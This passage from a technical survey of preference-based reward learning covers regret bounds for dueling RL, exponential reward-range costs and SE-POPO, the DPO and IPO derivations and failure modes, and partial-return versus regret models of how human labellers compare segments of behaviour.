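Here V_t is a d × d matrix that starts as a multiple of the identity matrix. Each comparison adds ΔΨ ΔΨᵀ to it, where ΔΨ is the difference between the features of the two trajectories. The set therefore narrows in directions where past pairs differed a lot. If earlier pairs differed in the number of cleared objects but never in the number of broken cups, the weight for broken cups remains uncertain, and the next pair will probably differ in broken cups. The factor b_t grows slowly, roughly as √(d log t). The constant κ is the largest value of 1/σ′(g) for any reward gap g that the assumptions allow. Since σ′(g) = p(1 − p), κ is the inverse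 of the smallest Fisher information a comparison could have. It is about 5 if gaps reach 1 and about 150 if they reach 5. With probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ chosen in advance, the set contains the true weights in every round.

For known dynamics, the abstract gives a regret bound equivalent to

R_T = Õ( W · H · d · √T )

W is a known upper limit on the length of the weight vector w\*, H is the number of steps in a trajectory, d is the number of features and T is the number of rounds. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. H appears because features that add up over H steps can be H times as large as those of one step. In this form, κ counts as a constant, but the full theorem also has a term proportional to κ d√T. Halving the bound on average regret takes four times as many rounds. The d√T growth is close to the best possible because it nearly matches a known lower bound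 for learning linear rewards from numerical feedback.

If the learner also has to discover the dynamics, the theorem's bound becomes

R_T = Õ( κ d√T + H² √(S A d T) + H^(3/2) S √(A d T) )

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. (The abstract has a somewhat different expression, which also grows with √T.) The first term comes from learning the weights from preferences, and the other two come from learning the dynamics. For a chat model, S would be the number of possible texts, which makes this bound useless. Fortunately, a chat model's dynamics are known, because each token simply joins the end of the text. The assumption that the features are known is harder to accept, since real reward models learn their own features from the comparisons.

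The third step is also a computational problem because it compares every policy with every other, including policies that depend on the whole history of a run. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the algorithm as infeasible to compute. Their method avoids this search by keeping a probability distribution over reward weights and dynamics and drawing two samples from it. The labeller then compares runs of the best policy for each sample. They measure *simple regret*, the shortfall of the final policy alone, so poor policies tried along the way do not count.

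### The exponential cost of a wide reward range

In online RLHF, labellers judge responses that the current policy generates during training. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), every earlier guarantee for online RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model required a number of labels that grew exponentially with R_max, the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. The proofs of these guarantees bound the error in the predicted preference probabilities, then convert it into an error in the rewards by dividing by σ′(g), the slope of the logistic function at a reward gap of g. At a gap of 10, this multiplies the error by about 22,000.

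Wide reward ranges are common in practice. If 99.9% of labellers prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the two rewards differ by 6.9 under the Bradley-Terry model. Earlier authors had suspected that the exponential growth might be unavoidable.

Chen and colleagues argue that it reflects a real weakness in how the algorithms choose comparison partners. Many algorithms draw one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Suppose the reference response has a reward of 0, the current policy's response has 7, and the best possible response has 10. Against the reference response, the current one loses about once in 1,100 comparisons and the best one about once in 22,000, so the learner would need thousands of labels to notice a difference. Against a partner with a reward of 7, the current response wins half the time and the best one wins 95% of the time, a difference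 that a dozen labels would usually reveal.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore replaces the partner as the policy improves. It works in intervals, each with a fixed partner, and the first partner is the reference policy. In each round, the current policy and the partner each write a response, a labeller picks one, and the algorithm updates the policy on all the labels so far. At the end of an interval, a random mixture of the policies tried during it becomes the partner for the next.

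SE-POPO also changes the exploration bonus, an extra term in the training objective that favours responses whose quality is still uncertain. Earlier algorithms gave the bonus for high potential reward, while SE-POPO gives it for a high potential win rate against the partner. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the number of labels needed to bring the policy's win rate close to the best policy's does not grow with R_max.

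A guarantee on win rate must still be converted into a guarantee on reward. Chen and colleagues prove that if the policy's response is at most 1 unit of reward better than the partner's, its shortfall in reward is at most 20 R_max times its shortfall in win rate, so the conversion factor is linear in R_max instead of exponential. When the partner is much worse than the best response, the best response wins almost always, so a policy with nearly the same win rate must be better than the partner by at least some constant amount. Each interval therefore raises the partner's reward by about that amount, and after roughly R_max intervals the partner is close enough to the best response for the linear conversion to apply.

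To get within ε of the best reward with probability at least 1 − δ, SE-POPO needs on the order of

d · R_max⁷ · log(|ℛ|/δ) / ε²

labels, ignoring further logarithmic factors, where |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward functions. Here d is the dimension of a known feature list for pairs of responses, and the theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in those features; an appendix extends it to more general cases. The seventh power is large. For R_max = 10, it is ten million, while exp(10) is about 22,000. If the earlier bounds grew exactly with exp(R_max), SE-POPO's would only be smaller for ranges above about 21, where the worst response would beat the best once in more than a billion comparisons. If they grew with exp(2R_max), the crossover would come at about 7. The result shows that exponential growth is avoidable in principle, but the explanation of why a weak partner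 wastes labels is probably more useful to developers than the bound.

SE-POPO showed small gains in experiments. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations, using a reward model instead of human labellers. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 73.0% for XPO, an earlier method with a reward-based bonus, and 72.4% for repeated DPO without a bonus. On AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark of chat responses, the length-controlled scores were 40.1 for SE-POPO, 38.2 for XPO and 36.1 for DPO. The SE-POPO model also wrote somewhat longer responses than the DPO model, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the simplified bonus they used in practice.

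*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests two choices of comparison partner. In one version of the training, both responses came from the current policy. In the other, one came from the previous policy and one from the original model. After three iterations, the win rates were 92.5% and 91.7%, respectively, but the average rewards were 0.21 and −2.63. This fits the theory, in which large differences in reward barely change a win rate that is already close to its maximum. However, the rewards come from a model, so the experiment does not show that people would notice the difference.

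Zhang and colleagues mainly address how to tell where labels are scarce. Their method, DEPO, keeps a matrix of past feature differences like the V_t of Dueling RL, with features taken from a language model's internal activations, and gives a larger bonus to pairs that differ in poorly covered directions. It scored 41.6 on AlpacaEval 2, against 40.1 for SE-POPO's approach in the same experiments. Even with better coverage, the bound on its regret, measured in win probabilities, still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the scale of the reward.

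*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an algorithm that has no exploration bonus and always draws the second response from the reference policy. Its regret still grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds. This regret includes the KL penalty, which makes the problem easier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight β, the best policy gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its probability under the reference policy. The reference policy therefore produces every response that the best policy would use.

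The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues assume a reward range of 1. A reference response is then never more than 1 unit worse than its competitor, and every comparison has a Fisher information of at least 0.197. Their main theorem, which also covers preferences with no underlying score, includes a factor of exp(1/β). This is about 22,000 when β = 0.1, so a weak penalty brings back an exponential factor.

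### Comparisons and numerical rewards

The random-utility version of the Bradley-Terry model gives one way to measure how much information the learner loses by receiving a bit instead of a number. In this model, the labeller perceives a difference between two responses that equals the true gap plus logistic noise, and reports only its sign. If the labeller could report the whole perceived difference, its Fisher information about the gap would be 1/3, whatever the size of the gap. The sign alone carries information p(1 − p), which is 75% of that at a gap of 0, 59% at a gap of 1 and 2% at a gap of 5. The loss is small in close comparisons but grows with the gap until almost no information is left. Real labellers may not be able to report the whole difference reliably.

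For problems with many steps, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) study whether the loss changes how the data needed grows with the task's difficulty, in *Is RLHF more difficult than standard RL?* Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) count that paper among those that rely on a well-behaved reward structure, such as a linear reward. Their own result, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, does not need such a structure. They first consider a learner that sees only the total reward at the end of each episode. It finds a policy within ε of the best after about C · d · H³ / ε² episodes, where H is again the number of steps and d now measures the complexity of the functions it must learn. C, the *coverability*, is small if one fixed distribution over states and actions covers everything the possible policies might visit.

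They then replace the total reward with one-bit comparisons against runs of a fixed reference policy. The learner reaches the same rate, apart from logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on how consistent the labeller is. This analysis assumes that the total reward lies between 0 and 1. A wider range would affect that constant, so the result does not contradict the exponential growth described above. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the algorithm also has to subtract the estimated value of the reference policy.

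Receiving feedback only once per episode can slow learning much more than receiving a bit instead of a number. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a family of problems with just two steps and known dynamics. A learner that receives the reward of each step needs a number of episodes that grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of reward parameters. If it receives only the total, the number grows exponentially with d. They regard comparisons as a weaker form of this end-of-episode feedback, so one-bit labels on whole trajectories are unlikely to avoid the problem. These examples are worst cases built for a proof.

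### One-bit verdicts on a single output

A thumbs up or down on a chatbot's answer is also one bit, but it applies to one response, not a pair. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains language models on such labels, and automatic checks that mark answers right or wrong also produce them. A label can also cover a whole trajectory, as in 2021 work by Chatterji and co-authors on feedback given once per episode. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that their own model is similar but uses the difference between two trajectories' features instead of one trajectory's features. Algorithms for single-trajectory labels do not carry over directly, because comparisons give the learner no information about one trajectory by itself.

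A simple model of such verdicts is

P(thumbs up for a) = σ( r(a) − c )

where c is the labeller's standard. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with c in place of the other response's reward, so a verdict works like a comparison with an imaginary response that always has reward c. It can therefore reveal something that comparisons cannot. If a model gives two wrong answers to a question, a comparison still has a winner, but two thumbs down show that both answers fall short. A constant added to all rewards is no longer invisible, provided that the standard stays the same.

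That condition is a weakness, because strict and lenient labellers have different standards c, and the same person may expect more from a poem than from a weather report. A learner trained on verdicts may therefore rate a response too highly because its labeller was lenient. In a comparison the standard cancels out, since (r(a) − c) − (r(b) − c) = r(a) − r(b).

Verdicts also tell the learner less than a comparison does about the gap between two responses. Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1, the standard is known to be 0, and the noise is the same as in a comparison. The responses get a thumbs up 88% and 73% of the time, and in about two cases out of three both get the same verdict. Together, the two verdicts have a Fisher information of 0.068 about the gap, roughly a third of what a single comparison provides. However, verdicts are easier to collect, because users can give them during an ordinary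 conversation without reading a second answer.

The difference grows as the policy improves. A developer can compare new responses against better ones, as SE-POPO does, but can't raise a user's standard in the same way. Once almost every response gets a thumbs up, further ratings provide very little information about which responses are best.

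## The Bradley-Terry assumption inside direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it still assumes a hidden score, because its loss is the reward-modelling loss with the reward rewritten in terms of the policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method to avoid RLHF's need for a second network and for new responses throughout reinforcement learning. In the paper's tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as existing methods.

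### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the standard RLHF objective, the expected reward minus the KL penalty with weight β. For any reward r, the policy that maximises this objective is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best one because the objective for a prompt x equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero if π equals π_r and negative otherwise.

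The next step solves this formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible text. However, it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. In that difference, Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( β log( π_r(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π_r(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

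The last step replaces π_r with the policy in training, π_θ, and applies the usual loss:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Training on each label raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, with a weight that shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

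The Bradley-Terry assumption enters in the line for P(y₁ over y₂). The two formulas before it hold for any reward and don't involve labellers. The cancellation would also work with Thurstone's normal curve in place of σ, but it needs the preference probability to depend on a difference of scores. The first formula separately assumes that the policy can take on any probabilities, which a language model with a finite number of parameters cannot do.

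Developers can minimise the DPO loss even if labellers do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that this produces the same policy as RLHF with the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward, as long as a best-fitting reward exists. So a poor fit alone is no reason to prefer one method over the other. The two methods produce different policies when no finite reward fits best.

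### When one response always wins

Take two responses, y₁ and y₂, that the reference policy produces equally often. Let h be the amount by which training shifts the log-odds between them:

h = log( π(y₁) / π(y₂) ) − log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) )

In this notation, DPO assumes that P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(βh), so its target for h is log(P / (1 − P)) / β. If y₁ wins 90% of the time, the target is 2.2/β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. If y₁ always wins, the target is infinite. The optimal policy then never produces y₂ for any β, so the KL penalty has no effect.

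When labellers unanimously prefer one response to another, as they might prefer a working program to a broken one, a policy may be right never to produce the rejected response. But a finite dataset can look unanimous when labellers are not. Azar and colleagues trained a policy over three responses on three labels, one per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO converged to always producing a, for every value of β they tried and in all ten runs. Yet if labellers preferred the winner of each pair only 80% of the time, they would still produce these three labels 51% of the time.

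Real preference datasets resemble this example because most responses appear in only one comparison. Azar and colleagues also point out that DPO's optimum gives zero probability to any response that loses all its comparisons, which in such a dataset means half of all responses.

Reward models have the same infinite optimum, but Azar and colleagues argue that in practice they never reach it. Developers regularise the reward model, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty works as intended in the reinforcement learning stage. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise in this way. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same explanation. The explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues did not test it on language models, and DPO developers can also stop training early.

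### ΨPO and IPO

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to an objective that they call ΨPO, of which RLHF and DPO are special cases:

maximise over π:  E[ Ψ( P(y over y′) ) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The response y comes from the policy π and is compared with y′, which comes from μ, the policy that produced the responses in the dataset. Ψ is any function that never decreases as the win probability rises.

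If Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, Ψ(P(y over y′)) equals r(y) − r(y′). The average of this difference over opposing responses y′ is r(y) minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective. This Ψ has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%, a weighting few developers would choose deliberately.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(q) = q instead, so the policy maximises its average win rate against μ, minus the KL penalty. A win rate cannot exceed 1. The formula for the best policy is the same as before, with the win rate P(y over μ) as the reward, so the target for the log-odds shift is

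h = ( P(y₁ over μ) − P(y₂ over μ) ) / β

In the example with two equally common responses, y₁ is compared with y₂ half the time and with a copy of itself the other half. The target then simplifies to (P − 0.5)/β, which is 0.4/β for P = 0.9 and 0.5/β for P = 1. The table shows how often each optimal policy produces y₁, starting from 50%.

| β | DPO, P = 0.9 | DPO, P = 1 | IPO, P = 0.9 | IPO, P = 1 |
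|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 100% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 100% | 59.9% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.5% | 100% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

A dataset contains labels and not win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that training on the labels leads to the same optimum on average. The loss for each pair is, up to a constant factor,

( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β) )²

where h(y_w, y_l) is the shift in favour of the preferred response. The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whereas this one rises again once h passes 1/(2β). When labellers disagree, the targets partly cancel. With nine labels for y₁ and one for y₂, the average target is 0.8 × 1/(2β), which is the 0.4/β from above. For the dataset with three labels, the IPO optimum at β = 1 produces a 45% of the time, b 32% and c 23%.

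IPO drops the Bradley-Terry curve but still gives every response one number, its average win rate, which depends on the opponents in the dataset. In the earlier example of three medical answers, the clean answer beat the misspelt one 99% of the time and the one with the wrong dose 90% of the time, and the misspelt answer beat the wrong dose 80% of the time. If all three are equally common in the data, their average win rates are 80% for the clean answer, 44% for the misspelt one and 27% for the wrong dose, which is a sensible order. If 90% of the answers are clean and the flawed ones make up 5% each, the misspelt answer's win rate falls to 7.4% and the wrong dose's to 12.5%, so IPO would favour the wrong dose over the misspelt answer. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairs drawn from the same mix also ranks them in this order.

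The fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows. With β = 0.1, the target multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred response by about 148. If the reference policy produces the rejected response 1,000 times as often as the preferred one, a policy that exactly meets the target still produces it nearly seven times as often. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this loss and the DPO loss both control only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Both probabilities can fall, and other responses, which labellers may never have seen, then become more likely.

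Later methods have adapted the squared loss. For example, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses an online version to train towards a Nash policy, one that no other policy beats more than half the time.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

Azar and colleagues' objection concerns the data. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) describe a failure that comes from the other assumption in the derivation, that the policy can take on any probabilities. This failure remains even if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, labels are unlimited and training finds the true minimum of the loss.

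In DPO, every policy implies a reward, β log(π_θ/π_ref), and a policy with few parameters can imply only a limited set of rewards. If the true reward is not among them (apart from constants that cancel), the model is *misspecified*. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then settles on the implied reward that minimises

Σ n(a, b) · KL( P_true(a over b) ‖ P_θ(a over b) )

Here n(a, b) is the number of times labellers compared a with b, and the KL divergence is between two yes-or-no probabilities. When an exact match exists, these counts don't affect the optimum. Otherwise the fit is best on the pairs that labellers compared most often and can be badly wrong on the rest.

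Their example has three responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and produces them with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0 and produces each response a third of the time. The implied rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so raising a's implied reward above c's pushes b's below c's. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between a and c. Response a wins 73% of them, and DPO matches this with βθ = 1. Response b then has the lowest implied reward, even though its true reward is the highest.

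RLHF would first fit a reward model, which does not have to respect the policy's limits, and then look for the best policy among those available. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for large β, where the policy moves only slightly. The effect is easier to see with β = 1:

| Policy | a (reward 2) | b (reward 3) | c (reward 1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
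| DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In this example, DPO leaves the policy worse than it was before training. With an accurate reward model, RLHF cannot reduce the expected reward, because it can always keep the reference policy. If most comparisons had been between a and b instead, DPO would have moved the policy in the right direction. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data that cover every response a policy might produce. Here the reference policy covers all three responses equally, so such coverage is not sufficient.

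Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the training data. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. A penalty restricts them to adjustments that would leave the RLHF policy roughly unchanged.

A reward model can be too limited as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out which method gives the better policy in each case, again with unlimited data:

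| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model can match the true reward** | Equal | RLHF at least as good |
| **Reward model cannot** | DPO at least as good | Either can be better |

Small reward models are common; Shi and colleagues mention one with 6 billion parameters used to train a policy with 175 billion. But a policy also has to learn a harder function, because a reward model scores a finished text, while the probability of each token under the best policy depends on the rewards of all the texts that could follow it.

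For the same reason, DPO can need more labels. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only k of d features affect the first token's reward. With n labels, the error of a reward model that exploits this sparsity shrinks in proportion to k log(d)/n, while DPO's error shrinks in proportion to d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, these rates are 69/n for the reward model and 1,000/n for DPO, ignoring constants. The construction is artificial, since it also fixes the second token's weights in advance.

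### Comparisons on language models

Gopalan and colleagues compared DPO, IPO and AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B, using MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions with up to ten possible answers each. In one setting, they trained on 80% of the MMLU-Pro questions, pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one, and tested on the rest. In the other, they trained on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, and tested on MMLU-Pro. They measured the percentage of correct answers in both settings.

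| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro pairs | 25.37 | 46.60 | 47.17 | 51.95 |
| UltraFeedback | 25.37 | 27.06 | 31.73 | 39.26 |

In the MMLU-Pro pairs the correct answer wins by construction, so P = 1 and DPO should ignore the KL penalty. DPO still came within 0.6 percentage points of IPO. But an exam is a lenient test of this failure, because never giving the wrong answer is the goal. Moving too far from the reference policy should do more harm on tasks outside the training data, and DPO did do worse on those. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored below the original model in five of the ten subjects that the paper lists, including a drop from 38.1% to 32.6% in history, while IPO improved on the original model in all ten. This is consistent with Azar and colleagues' theory, but also with misspecification. The accuracy figures don't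 show how far each policy had moved from the reference, and the comparison does not include RLHF.

Shi and colleagues compared DPO with RLHF using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), a dataset of safety preferences, and an existing reward model as the ground truth. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Over three random seeds, RLHF beat an online version of DPO when only the policy was limited, and lost when only the reward model was limited. It also lost when both were limited, probably because the limited reward model was very weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, an ordinary reward model was more accurate than the reward implied by a DPO policy, particularly when labels were scarce. The experiments were small, but their results match the predictions.

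None of these experiments shows a language model giving zero probability to every losing response. That outcome occurs at the optimum of the loss, which Azar and colleagues approached by training for 18,000 steps on a problem with three responses. Training normally stops much earlier for language models, whose responses share parameters, so a label for one response affects many others. The developers of Olmo 3 use DPO on pairs in which the larger model's response is always labelled the winner, and no finite reward gap can fit such labels. In a case like this, β alone is a poor guide to how far the policy will move, because that also depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

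## What a labeller judges when comparing two stretches of behaviour

When a labeller compares two answers to a prompt, the score in the Bradley-Terry model is the reward of each answer. The right score for a two-second clip of a robot is less obvious, because the robot was somewhere before the clip began and will keep moving after it ends. A model of the labeller therefore needs separate assumptions about the shape of the noise, which is logistic in Bradley-Terry, and the quantity the labeller compares. Most work on segments of behaviour, including that of Christiano and colleagues, assumes this quantity is the sum of the rewards inside the segment.

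### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the *partial return*. For a segment τ with states s_t and actions a_t, and without discounting, the usual model is

G(τ) = Σ R(s_t, a_t)

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = σ( G(τ₁) − G(τ₂) )

Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal five squares away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that labellers split evenly. Knox and colleagues suspected, from a similar example, that most people would choose the segment in which the robot gets closer.

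They propose that labellers judge a segment by its *regret*, which measures how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the highest that is still achievable after taking action a there. Then

regret(τ) = Σ [ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ]

P(τ₁ over τ₂) = σ( regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁) )

An optimal action adds nothing to the regret, and a mistake adds whatever it costs in expected return. If the environment involves no chance, the values of the intermediate states cancel and the sum becomes

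regret(τ) = V\*(start) − ( G(τ) + V\*(end) )

The robot starts five squares from the goal, so V\*(start) is −5. Two steps towards the goal leave it three squares away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps in the other direction leave it seven squares away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of labellers choose the first segment.

The two models also treat luck differently. A lottery ticket that costs 1 and pays 100 once in a thousand times loses 0.9 on average. Judged by partial return, buying a winning ticket is much better than buying none. But its regret is 0.9, the same as for a losing ticket, because the decision to buy was equally bad. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the question is put. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*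 (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a third quantity, the *change in expected return*, G(τ) + V\*(end) − V\*(start). This is regret with the sign reversed when chance plays no part, and otherwise it also includes good and bad luck.

| Segment | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −4 | 4 |
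| Buying a ticket that wins | 99 | 99 | 0.9 |
| Buying a ticket that loses | −1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Not buying a ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial return and regret give the same probabilities if transitions are deterministic, both segments start in the same state and both end the episode, because V\*(start) then cancels and V\*(end) is zero. A chatbot that answers a single prompt meets all three conditions. The probabilities can differ in a longer conversation, where a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but make a much better answer possible in the next turn. Only the regret model counts that benefit.

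Both models assume that the labeller's goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards, one for each step, which isn't true of every goal. The regret model also assumes that labellers can recognise optimal behaviour, which is hard in a domain they don't know well.

### Human preferences in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues needed labellers whose reward function they already knew. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and taught them a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game,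 the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

The researchers measured the fit of each model with the usual loss, after adjusting the scale of the rewards. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. On held-out answers, the partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The regret model fit better, but neither fit very well. A model would get a loss of 0.57 by giving every actual answer a probability of about 57%. Part of the remaining loss was unavoidable because participants could also answer "same", which the researchers counted as half a vote for each segment.

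A second test did not depend on the overall fit. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, participants tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test. Participants therefore took into account where the van started and ended, which partial return ignores.

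Knox and colleagues then used the labels to learn reward functions. With about 180 labels or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to help that model. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced policies worse than driving at random.

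The control groups in the experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues received no instruction about what to compare, and in all four groups their answers also fit regret better than partial return. A rule that always picks the segment with lower regret matched between 56% and 73% of each group's answers, while a rule that picks the one with higher partial return matched between 49% and 60%. All of this evidence comes from small grid games with a clear destination, where it is easy to see whether the van is making progress. It is good evidence that people don't judge by partial return alone, but weaker evidence that they judge by regret in harder tasks.

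### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues also compared the models on identifiability, which does not depend on how people behave. Suppose labellers follow a preference model exactly and compare every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely often. The model is *identifiable* if every reward function that fits these labels perfectly has the same optimal policies as the true one.

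The regret model is identifiable even if labellers make no errors. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have more, so the optimal segments are exactly those that no other segment beats more than half the time. These segments show which actions are optimal in each state.

One problem with partial return is that even a perfectly consistent labeller's choices may not show which action is better. For example, an agent might choose between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win 11 or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking, but would not be if the prize were 9. A consistent labeller who judges by partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases, so the labels are the same. If the labeller judges by regret, both outcomes of the gamble beat the safe action when the prize is 11 and lose to it when the prize is 9. Under the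 partial return model, the labels in this example reveal the size of the rewards only if labellers are inconsistent.

Even with noisy labels, comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine a constant added to the reward at every step. This constant is harmless in one-step problems, but in the grid it can reverse the goal. If each step earns 1 point instead of losing 1, the robot does best by never reaching its destination, yet every such comparison has the same probability as before. Labels on one-step segments also contain no information about the discount factor.

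The regret model is much harder to fit. V\* depends on the reward function, so each time training adjusts the reward, the algorithm has to work out the best available behaviour again. Knox and colleagues approximated V\* by preparing a set of policies in advance and using the best of them in each state.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that methods based on partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models have the form

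P(τ₁ over τ₂) = σ( Σ g(s_t, a_t) over τ₁ − Σ g(s_t, a_t) over τ₂ )

and training finds whichever function g fits the labels. If labellers judge by partial return, g is the reward. If they judge by regret, g is the *optimal advantage*, A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. In the grid example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but g is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away from it. A developer who assumes partial return would take these numbers for rewards.

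With an exact A\*, this mistake does not harm the final policy. The best action in every state earns 0 and no action earns more, so a policy that maximises the supposed reward always takes the best action, whatever the discount factor. Learning can even be faster than with the true reward, because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In simulations with 100 small grid worlds, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

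A learned advantage is never exact, however, and the labels don't determine its additive constant. If we add 1.5 to both numbers in the example, a step towards the goal gets 1.5 and a step away gets -0.5, but all preference probabilities stay the same. A robot that steps away and back now gains 1 point each time, so it can collect points forever by never finishing. If such loops lose points instead, the policy will always try to end the episode, even in tasks where it should keep going.

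Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs with labels generated from regret. Treating g as a reward gave a different result from using it correctly in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which approach did better. So the mistake is usually harmless, and it is always harmless if the highest value of g in every state is 0. The learned values come closer to meeting that condition if the comparisons include segments that continue after the end of an episode, where nothing more happens and the reward is 0. A developer who is confident that labellers judge by regret can avoid the problem by always choosing the action with the highest g, which requires no reinforcement learning.

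Chatbot developers collect preferences about the next response in a conversation, then train the model to maximise the score of each response separately, as if the conversation ended there. If the score is a reward, this ignores later turns, and Knox and colleagues find no justification for it. If the score is an advantage, maximising it one response at a time is correct, because the labellers have already taken the rest of the conversation into account. The experiments with vans and grids cannot show whether labellers think ahead in this way.

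### Contrastive preference learning

Contrastive preference learning, which Hejna and co-authors introduced in 2023, starts from the regret model but learns a policy directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't need to recompute the best behaviour each time the reward changes.

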